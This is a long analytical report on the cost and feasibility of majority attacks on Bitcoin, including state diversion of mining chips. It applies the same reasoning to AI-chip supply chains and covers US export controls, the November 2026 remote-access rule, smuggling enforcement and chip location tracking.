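When two versions of the ledger compete, Bitcoin's software follows the one with more computational work behind it. In a double-spend, an attacker pays a merchant and, while waiting for the goods, mines a private version in which the same coins go to one of the attacker's own addresses. Once the private version has more work, the attacker publishes it, other computers switch to it, and the merchant's payment disappears.

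An attacker with less than half of the hashrate needs luck. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, calculated in 2008 that an attacker with 30% would succeed about 18% of the time against a merchant who waits for five blocks, and 4% of the time against one who waits for ten.

An attacker with more than half of the mining power always catches up eventually, but slowly if its majority is small. Suppose it finds 11 blocks for every 10 that other miners find, so that it gains one block every 100 minutes. On average, it needs about 10 hours to catch up from six blocks behind and 10 days to catch up from a full day (144 blocks) behind.

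A majority attacker can also exclude transactions by leaving unwanted payments out of its own blocks and refusing to build on any block that contains them. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that other miners would drop those payments too, because a block the majority ignores earns nothing. Kaiser, Jurado and Ledger (2018), in *The Looming Threat of China*, call this tactic punitive forking. The attacker could even ignore every block but its own and collect all the rewards.

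Miners with a majority of the network's computing power cannot spend other people's coins, because each payment needs a signature that only the owner's private key can produce. They cannot raise the block reward either, because users' software rejects any block that breaks the rules. They could change the conventions miners follow among themselves, such as which branch to extend, but they could change the rules that users' software checks only if exchanges and merchants stopped checking. Kroll and colleagues make the broader claim that a cartel of miners could change any rule that consensus enforces.

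### Why anyone would attack

Kroll and colleagues doubted that double-spending could be profitable, because people would stop accepting bitcoin once they feared double-spending, and the attacker would have to keep outspending all other miners in the meantime. They thought an attack meant to destroy the currency was more plausible, and named it the Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make America's gold reserve radioactive so that his own gold gains value.

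Their model is a game between two players, Bond and Auric. Bond represents everyone who holds bitcoin, which is worth B to them, and Auric would gain A from destroying it. Bond first sets the mining reward C, and ordinary miners spend C on mining. Auric then either spends slightly more than C to destroy the currency or does nothing. If A is less than B, Bond sets the reward at A and the currency survives. If A is greater than B, the currency isn't worth saving. To protect bitcoin, its users therefore have to pay miners at least as much as any attacker would gain from destroying it.

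Bond may not know A. If A is equally likely to take any value from zero to a maximum M, and M is more than B/2, Bond does best by setting the reward at B/2. The currency then survives with probability B/(2M). For example, if B is 100 and M is 80, the reward is 50 and the chance of survival is 62.5%. An attacker can exploit this uncertainty by bluffing. If its threat is credible enough, holders sell, miners leave and an attack becomes cheaper, so the currency may collapse before anyone attacks it.

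Real users have less freedom than Bond, because Bitcoin's reward follows a fixed schedule. The reward is worth about $8.5 billion a year at the early December 2026 price of $52,000 per bitcoin. A large government could value Bitcoin's destruction at more than that, for example if it blamed Bitcoin for capital flight or sanctions evasion. Kroll and colleagues considered governments the most likely attackers.

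Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, starts from an attacker who wants a profit. Miners keep joining until their costs equal what the network pays them. An attacker has to match their computing power, so an attack costs roughly what the network pays out while it lasts. In simplified form, Bitcoin is safe only if

a × k × p > V

where a is the attacker's hashrate as a multiple of everyone else's, k is the length of the attack in blocks, p is the payment per block and V is what the attack yields. At $52,000 a bitcoin, p is about $162,500. With a = 1.1 and k = 60, which corresponds to the 10-hour attack above, the cost is about $10.7 million. The attacker also collects block rewards, so Budish finds that its net cost could be zero under ideal conditions. Anyone who could rent that much hashrate would profit by reversing a large enough payment.

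Nobody can rent that much mining capacity, because the chips are specialised and most are already in use. An attacker has to own the chips, which become almost worthless if the attack ruins Bitcoin. Budish estimates that this raises the cost by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The figures for late 2026 fall within that range. At the price American Bitcoin paid in 2025, machines to match a network of 1,000 EH/s would cost about $22 billion, roughly 2,000 times the $10.7 million.

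This protection is much weaker against a state. A government that wants Bitcoin to fail accepts the loss of the machines, and one that requisitioned the chips may have paid little for them. Budish mentions legal punishment as another way to make attackers lose their equipment, but a government is unlikely to prosecute an attack it carried out.

Diverting more efficient chips to an attacker also makes an attack cheaper. In the model of Capponi and colleagues, more efficient hardware hardly changes the cost of an attack, because each hash gets cheaper but the network that the attacker must match grows. If only the attacker receives the new hardware, its hashes get cheaper and the rest of the network doesn't grow.

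### Why the cost estimates differ

Nuzzi, Waters and Andrade of the data company Coin Metrics published a study of attack costs in February 2024. The Block's *Attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum now 'economically unfeasible'* reports their finding that an attacker would have to spend more than $20 billion to produce enough machines. They assumed the attacker could not buy that many and would have to copy an existing model. According to ForkLog, Nuzzi said only the old Antminer S9 could be copied. ForkLog also mentions 7 million Antminer S21s, which must be a mistake, since at 200 TH/s each they would produce 1,400 EH/s, more than the entire network in late 2026.

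Another 2024 paper, by Farokhnia and Goharshady, arrived at a much lower figure of $6.77 billion. According to DSHR (2025), a technology blog, they assume the attacker buys machines at current prices without a bulk discount, and they leave out electricity as small by comparison. An order as large as the whole installed base would push prices up sharply, since far smaller orders were enough to triple them in the 2021 shortage. The pricing assumption could therefore understate the cost. Farokhnia and Goharshady say it can only overstate it, which would be true of a modest order.

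Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, estimated in 2025 that a one-week attack would cost about $6 billion: $4.6 billion for hardware, $1.34 billion for data centres and $0.13 billion for electricity.

| Estimate | Attacker's aim | What it counts | Total | Hardware price it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues, 2013 | Destroy the currency | Spending on mining | More than the mining reward; no dollar total | None |
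| Budish, 2024 | Profit or sabotage | Payments to miners, about $36 million a day in recent years; hardware too if it loses its value | 1,000 to 10,000 times higher with hardware | None |
| Nuzzi, Waters and Andrade, 2024 | Control the network | Making copies of an old machine | Over $20 billion | About $36 per TH/s |
| Farokhnia and Goharshady, 2024 | Profit from a fall in price | Hardware at market prices | $6.77 billion | About $12 per TH/s |
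| Harvey, 2025 | One week of control | Hardware, sites and electricity | About $6 billion | About $4 per TH/s |

The last column divides each hardware cost by the size of the network, using 558 EH/s for the 2024 estimates and 1,035 EH/s for Harvey's. Differences in this cost per unit of hashrate account for most of the disagreement between the estimates. American Bitcoin paid about $22 per TH/s for new machines, so Harvey's figure makes sense only for used ones, and there aren't enough used machines for sale to match the network. The problem with copies of the S9 would be power. They use 98 joules per terahash, so enough of them to match the mid-2024 network would have drawn about 55 gigawatts.

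For a government that controls the foundries, the total cost matters less than availability, which Nuzzi and his colleagues saw as the main obstacle. Such a government doesn't have to copy an old machine, because the foundries already have the masks for the newest chips.

### A state that takes every new chip

Suppose a state diverts all new chips from the start. If P is the hashrate of one year's production, and H₀ and d are again the starting hashrate and the yearly loss, the state overtakes everyone else after t years when

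P × t > H₀ × (1 − d)^t

With P = 300 EH/s a year, H₀ = 1,000 EH/s and d = 15%, the state has 600 EH/s after two years and the other miners have 723. The state overtakes them after 2.3 years, when both have about 690. Raising d from 3% to 21%, the range of estimates for a production halt, shortens that time only from 3.0 to 2.1 years, and varying P changes it more.

| Production diverted per year | Time to overtake | If the state's machines also wear out at 15% a year |
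|---|---|---|
| 150 EH/s | 3.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 300 EH/s | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 465 EH/s | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 600 EH/s | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |

A determined government could raise P by giving mining chips more of the fab's capacity. To overtake the network within a year, it would need 850 EH/s. At 1,200 TH/s per wafer, that is about 710,000 wafers, or less than 5% of TSMC's 2025 output. If only a quarter of TSMC's lines are suitable, those wafers would take up 19% of the suitable lines' capacity and displace phone and AI chips.

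The wait would also be longer because a fab needs four to six months to complete an order, and the state would then have to turn the chips into working machines. If other miners restarted all of the estimated 252 EH/s of idle hardware, the estimate would rise from 2.3 years to 2.7.

The model also assumes that one government controls both TSMC and Samsung, but none does. If Taiwan took all of TSMC's output, 82% of the total, while Samsung kept supplying ordinary miners, Taiwan would need about three years to overpower the network, even if its own machines never failed. By then the other designers would probably have moved their chips to Samsung, and Taiwan might never succeed.

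A government that already hosts many machines could overtake the rest of the network much sooner. If it seized 367 EH/s on its own territory, roughly the American share in the higher-quality estimate for mid-2026, and received all new production, it would do so in eight to ten months. The United States would need Taiwan and South Korea to hand over the new chips.

Electricity is a harder constraint than chips. At 15 J/TH, machines producing 690 EH/s would draw about 10.4 gigawatts, nearly a third of Taiwan's average electricity generation. If each machine produced 200 TH/s, the state would need about 345 sites of 10,000 machines. The electricity would cost $12.4 million a day at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A diversion that began in December 2026 would succeed in 2029, after the next halving. A majority miner who took every block would then earn about 225 bitcoins a day, worth $11.7 million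 at $52,000 each, which is almost enough to pay for the electricity. If the attack halved bitcoin's price, the state would lose more than $6 million a day.

A double-spend might need the machines for only a few hours, but the state would still have to build the sites and connect them to the grid. The state could block certain payments only while it held a majority of the network's computing power, so to block them permanently it would have to keep replacing worn-out machines.

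### Could the diversion stay hidden?

Observers might not detect the buildup from the hashrate alone. If the state mined through ordinary pools while it built its fleet, the network's hashrate would grow 15% a year, less than half the 2025 rate, and reach about 1,380 EH/s after 2.3 years.

Customers would notice much sooner, because about 1.5 million machines a year would not arrive. Canaan and Bitdeer would have to explain to shareholders why they had no chips to sell. Dubach's *Bitcoin Security* lists hardware purchases, power requirements and changes in mining activity among the practical obstacles to a secret attack. A state could avoid the purchases by requisitioning chips, but it could hardly hide 10 gigawatts of new demand from grid operators and satellites.

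A smaller diversion would be easier to hide but wouldn't work. If everyone's machines wear out at the same rate, the state's share of the network gradually approaches its share of new machines. A state that quietly takes 10% of production ends up with about 10% of the hashrate. To overtake the rest of the network, it has to take more than half of production, and even with 60% it would need eight years.

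Chip designers also have opportunities for concealment. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (Courtois and Bahack, 2014) lists ways a manufacturer could cheat its customers, without accusing any company of doing so. In a "secret production attack," the manufacturer hides how many machines it has sold so that buyers overestimate their future earnings and order more. The aim is to sell machines, not to gather a secret majority. A "device hoarding attack," in which the manufacturer delays delivery for as long as a year and mines with the customers' machines in the meantime, is closer to what a state would do.

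In one example of a backdoor, the manufacturer sells a chip that draws 3.2 watts, although the advertised hashing needs only 1 watt. The other 2.2 watts power hidden circuits that mine for the manufacturer at the customer's expense. The chip contacts the manufacturer only when it finds a block, which is rare.

This trick would be much harder today. A 15 J/TH machine that hid the same proportion of its work would need chips that actually ran at under 5 J/TH, better than the 6 to 7 J/TH Bitdeer reported from laboratory tests of its next chip. Laboratories also take new chips apart, and extra hashing circuits would be hard to miss.

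Market concentration has increased since 2014, when Courtois and Bahack counted about a dozen manufacturers. Three now account for 99% of the machines in the Cambridge survey. Manufacturers also mine more openly. Capponi and colleagues noted in 2021 that Canaan had a policy of not mining for itself, but it has since started. Bitdeer runs more than 6% of the network. A designer that keeps its best machines no longer looks unusual, so a modest diversion would be harder to notice.

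Kaiser and colleagues examined other sources of China's power over Bitcoin, including mining pools, regulation and control of the internet. In June 2018, pools with managers in China directed 74% of the world's hashrate. A pool's manager chooses which payments go into a block and sends out the finished blocks, so Chinese authorities could have used the managers to influence machines abroad. But miners who notice an attack can switch to another pool within minutes, which they couldn't do if the state owned the machines.

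China lost much of that position when it banned mining in 2021. The largest pool is now American, and China hosts about 12% of the hashrate. China still controls its own internet, however, and Kaiser and colleagues cite research in which an attacker who isolates other miners from the network needs only 40% of the hashrate to control it. At that threshold, the diversion would take 1.7 years instead of 2.3.

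### Changing the mining algorithm

Bitcoin's users could respond to an attack by replacing SHA-256 with another function. The state's chips can compute only SHA-256, so the change would immediately make years of diverted production useless. The threat alone might deter a government that wanted to control Bitcoin or earn money from it. The developers of Monero, a smaller cryptocurrency, made a similar change in April 2018, after Bitmain announced a specialised machine for mining it.

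The change would also ruin honest miners, whose machines would cost about $22 billion to replace at 2025 prices. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden contrast such "scorched earth" outcomes with punishment that falls only on the attacker. Budish summarises their result as showing that targeted punishment is impossible for a broad class of systems that includes Bitcoin. Many miners would probably reject the change and keep the old version running, which would leave two currencies and a dispute over which was the real Bitcoin.

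After a change of mining algorithm, the new network would be vulnerable at first because it would have to run on general-purpose processors, and anyone with a large data centre could try to gain a majority of the computing power. New specialised chips would eventually appear, but they would come from the same foundries, so a state that still controlled TSMC and Samsung could repeat the attack. A government that only wanted to damage Bitcoin might regard forcing the change as a success.

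### Rejecting the attacker's blocks

Users can also tell their software to ignore a particular branch, even if it has the most work. This keeps honest miners' equipment usable. Bitcoin's community did something similar on 11 March 2013, when a software bug split the ledger in two. Kroll and colleagues describe how miners agreed to abandon the longer branch and gave up the rewards they had earned on it.

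In 2013, however, most miners cooperated. They moved their machines to the shorter branch until it became the longer one, and the usual rule applied again. Against a hostile majority, users would have to keep overriding that rule, because the attacker could publish another branch from new addresses. Each time, users would have to agree on which blocks to reject. Exchanges might manage to agree after one dramatic reversal of payments. Exclusion is harder to prove, because a block that omits a payment looks like any other valid block.

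Honest miners might instead try to win back the lead. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, show that a victim who can obtain hashrate may strike back by extending the original branch. The prospect of a costly war of attrition can deter an attacker. Nuzzi made a related argument about governments, and Unchained (2024) quotes him as saying that retaliation makes an ideological attack costly in every round and that "in the end, the network survives." Diversion weakens this defence because victims need spare hashrate to retaliate, and if the state has taken all the new machines, they would have only old, inefficient ones to bring back.

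### A collapse in the price

A fall in bitcoin's price would reduce the value of both the attacker's machines and any coins it stole. This risk strongly deters a company like Bitmain, which depends on selling mining machines. It would also restrain a government that holds bitcoin or hosts a large mining industry.

But an attacker can also bet on the collapse. In 2013, Kroll and colleagues thought nobody could place a large enough bet against bitcoin to pay for an attack. According to DSHR, Farokhnia and Goharshady found that annual trading in bitcoin derivatives, contracts whose value depends on bitcoin's price, is now more than a thousand times the cost of the hardware. Trading volume overstates what one attacker could earn, though. Dubach notes that margin calls (demands for more collateral) and exchanges' risk controls could stop the attacker from collecting. Exchanges might also suspend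 trading once the attack became obvious.

A lower bitcoin price makes it easier for a government that wants to destroy Bitcoin to overpower the network. At the hashprice of late November 2026, halving the price of bitcoin would cut daily revenue on 1 PH/s to about $12.85, while electricity for 1 PH/s of 15 J/TH machines costs $18 a day at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even miners with efficient machines would start switching them off, which would lower the hashrate the state had to beat.

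## Applying the method to AI chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the multiplications that train and run systems such as chatbots. TSMC makes most of the leading accelerators, as it does most mining chips, so Taiwan's authority over the fabs matters for both. Most of the method's other questions have different answers for AI chips. American companies design nearly all the leading accelerators, which also need memory and packaging that few factories can supply. The world's stock of accelerators has been more than doubling every year.

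### Tracing the supply

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, a database from a research group that measures trends in AI, covers five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The first four are American, so the US government can give them orders directly, as the Chinese government can with the mining-chip designers Bitmain and MicroBT. TSMC makes the main accelerators for the four American companies. SMIC makes Huawei's, although some earlier ones contained chips that TSMC had made for Sophgo.

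An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. South Korea could therefore stop production of most accelerators even if TSMC kept making the processors. It couldn't stop production of Bitmain's chips this way, because they don't use HBM.

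The processor and memory then go onto a shared piece of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC also dominates this step, and in 2023 a shortage of packaging capacity held back Nvidia's output more than a shortage of wafers did.

| Stage | Main companies | Governments with direct authority | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China | Other designers, if customers adapt their software |
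| Fabrication | TSMC; SMIC for Huawei | Taiwan; China | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Chinese makers, at an early stage |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Intel and specialist packagers, with less capacity |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, and the United States through parts | None |

The longer supply chain for AI chips makes it easier for a state to deny accelerators to others but harder to seize them for itself. Each extra stage is another place where a government can stop production, and stopping one stage is enough. A state that wants to seize accelerators needs every stage to keep working, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia's wafers and packages.

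The buyers are also easier to identify than miners. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. From chip purchases, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It finds that Google held the most, largely on chips of its own design. An official tracing most accelerators could start with these five companies' accounts. The other 29% would be much harder to trace, and includes chips held by the small cloud companies and resellers that smugglers can use.

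Cutting off all AI-chip customers would cost a foundry far more than cutting off its mining-chip customers. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, compared with roughly 1% for mining chips. Banning sales to particular buyers would cost much less, because other customers are waiting for the wafers. The United States has chosen this kind of restriction.

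### Mining chips and AI chips side by side

The defect figures in this table come from the same yield model used for SMIC's mining chip, but with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a good result for a mature process.

| | Mining chip | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Chip size | About 20 mm² | Up to about 800 mm², often with two or more in a package |
| Memory needs | Almost none | Often more than 100 gigabytes of HBM |
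| Tolerance of defects | High: 98% of chips are perfect, and the rest can usually still mine | Lower: 45% are perfect, and makers must switch off faulty parts of the others |
| Value of older nodes | Poor when the hashprice is low, because electricity costs more than the chip earns | Considerable, if the buyer can connect many chips and power them |
| Reuse for other work | None beyond SHA-256 | Wide, from language models to weather forecasts |
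| Growth of the installed base | 35% in 2025, then almost none up to November 2026 | About 2.5-fold a year |
| Visibility of buyers | Low, because pools hide where miners are | High for the five largest owners, low for resellers and for customers who rent |

Unlike a mining chip, an AI chip can be put to many uses, which weakens a government's position because it can't tell from the chip what the owner will use it for. A company can buy accelerators to recommend videos and later use them to train a language model. The government then has to either block a lot of harmless trade or rely on what customers say they will do.

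Denial also works less well for AI chips than for mining chips, because AI chips made on older nodes remain useful. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C accelerators could perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's comparable system, which had 72 much better processors. Huawei's system drew nearly four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. An AI company with a big enough power supply can still train its model on such a system, whereas a miner with machines that inefficient might lose money on every hash, because miners compete for a fixed payout.

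Being denied new chips also harms miners and AI users differently. When others upgrade, an old mining machine earns less because the difficulty rises, while an old AI accelerator does as much work as before. The accelerator's owner still falls behind competitors, which matters a great deal to an owner racing them but much less to a hospital that only wants to keep running its current software.

### What growth does to a halt

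Researchers often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a processor that Nvidia launched in 2022. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* summarises an earlier Epoch estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022.

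When sales keep multiplying at a steady rate, the total stock soon grows at about the same rate. If S is the stock today, g the yearly growth factor and d the share of chips lost each year, then after one year:

with normal supply: S × g

with no new chips: S × (1 − d)

shortfall = 1 − (1 − d) / g

Reliable figures for how fast accelerators wear out are hard to find, so the table uses the same 15% as for mining machines.

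| Case | Growth factor (g) | After a year of normal supply | After a year without new chips | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, since 2024 | 2.5 | 50 million | 17 million | 66% |
| AI, earlier estimate | 3.3 | 66 million | 17 million | 74% |
| Mining, as in 2025 | 1.35 | 1,350 EH/s | 850 EH/s | 37% |
| Mining, as in the year to late 2026 | 1.0 | 1,000 EH/s | 850 EH/s | 15% |

The rate at which chips wear out hardly matters for AI. Even if no accelerators failed, the world would have 60% less computing power a year into a cutoff than it would have had without one. Nearly all of that loss comes from missed growth, so a slowdown in AI spending would weaken a government's leverage over AI chips even if the supply chain didn't change. Chips already in production would also reduce the loss in the first few months, as they would for miners.

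Growth also speeds up diversion. A state that took every new accelerator would own more computing power than everyone else combined after about eight months, compared with 2.3 years for mining chips. Passing 50% would give the state no particular new ability, though, whereas a miner with more than half of the hashrate can rewrite the ledger.

### Sales to China

The Trump administration relaxed the controls on direct sales in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP), the same measure as in the foundry rule, under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500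 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips don't.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers. An outside laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States. President Trump said the US government would receive 25% from the H200 sales, as reported in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

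Approval hasn't led to much trade. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report from congressional records that the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s. If each approved chip matched an H200, which has about the computing power of an H100, they would have been about 4% of the world's stock that month.

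Congress is trying to make the limits stricter and harder for a president to relax. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. (Lau and colleagues describe the draft that circulated in November as a permanent ban.)
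- The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. US officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies anyway.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.

Negotiators softened the Match Act slightly. Equipment makers would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned such service. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Netherlands would bear a good part of the cost.

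### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A customer can use an accelerator without possessing it. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the text didn't expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips appeared free to rent them abroad. Data centres for this trade grew quickly in Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an early 2025 discussion, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia alone had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

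ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power. They made up a third of the computing power in clusters large enough to train leading models, or around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative. In April it estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of the total, but it has since changed its model, so the drop doesn't prove that Chinese companies are renting less.

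The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips.

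The rule covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Data centres that pool their resources count as one under the rule, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between two buildings. The rule also applies to chips already in place if their use changes. Data centres that were serving the restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

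The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A separate licence requirement covers all advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent don't need this licence if the Bureau receives the monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the other law firms' summaries list only the first five countries.

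The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The exemption could be large. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. A video platform needs recommendations, and an inspector would struggle to tell from outside whether the same chips were also training a chatbot. ChinaTalk also points out that the rule doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

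In ChinaTalk's model, stopping ten percentage points of China's rented computing power would delay the country's most useful computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title therefore implies that the rule stops roughly half of the rented computing power. The gap between Chinese and American AI models would probably be smaller than the delay in chips, because followers can learn from a leader's published or stolen work.

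The legal basis is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau used to advise companies that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also asked Congress for a law to cover remote access, which it would not have needed if it already had the power. The Bureau now says its 2023 rule already covered some of this business, and Holland & Knight notes that the Bureau advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

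#### A side effect on mining chips

The November rule also removes the main way mining chips avoided needing an AI-chip licence, which was an attestation that each package has few enough transistors. According to National Law Review, this attestation no longer works when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in several other groups of countries, or in one of the five newly controlled countries. The designer now generally has to be approved or authorised.

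Bitmain and MicroBT can be neither, and Canaan and Bitdeer would need the Bureau to approve them. If the Bureau applies the text as written, TSMC and Samsung must treat these companies' advanced chips as data-centre AI processors and get a licence before delivering them anywhere in the world. Block, which is on the approved list, can carry on as before.

The Bureau may well grant licences or issue an exemption, since mining chips can't multiply and so are no use for AI. But the foundries are acting before it decides. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, even though phone processors, like mining chips, aren't data-centre chips. The AI rule may therefore have given the US government more power over mining than any measure aimed at miners.

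### What the departments have said about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud-computing company and was a large buyer of Nvidia chips. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement about their investigation of it. MeriTalk and dpa-AFX report the same sequence:

1. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
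2. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
3. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. In the same month, Commerce agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive.
4. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announces no charges and doesn't identify the chips or rules involved, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out. It is therefore evidence of how enforcement works, but not that any particular chip reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

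On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. That was at least 22 months after the investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. TSMC cut off Sophgo about three months before the government listed it. In both cases the supplier could act on suspicion while officials were still collecting evidence, so a government that relies only on formal listings will usually act late.

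Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the Megaspeed listing lacks the footnote that normally extends such restrictions to foreign-made goods. The Bureau replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. This is plausible because a separate rule already brings foreign-made AI chips under American jurisdiction.

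The joint statement also says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes an earlier case, Operation Gatekeeper, in which a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. According to the charges, the network relabelled chips with an invented brand, and one defendant helped stage sham inspections.

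### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to catch this kind of deception. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, so a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip in neighbouring Johor wasn't in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but that would give investigators a reason to visit.

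The Chip Security Act's provisions on location tracking have changed several times. The 2025 draft would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 didn't require companies to add tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). According to Eastland, the version bound for the defence act requires either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory.

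An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This requirement makes infeasibility a weak objection to tracking, though software that a cooperative customer installs is easier to build than a location check that resists a determined smuggler.

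Buyers may distrust such checks for the same reason that American officials distrust Bitmain's firmware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied building any backdoors. An American tracking requirement gives Chinese customers another reason to prefer Huawei.

Location checks also don't detect rental, because a chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents is still at the location listed in its export papers. To find out who is renting the chip, officials have to rely on the customer checks in the November rule.

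### The case for governing AI through chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known early case for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that chips are a better point of control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, governments can count chips and withhold them from particular users, and very few companies make them. Governments could use chips to see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources toward uses they favour, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommended exempting small-scale computing.

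Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Outsiders found those sites without access to sales records. The percentage covers only sites that Epoch knows about, so a well-hidden site wouldn't be counted.

#### Does it speed up China's own industry?

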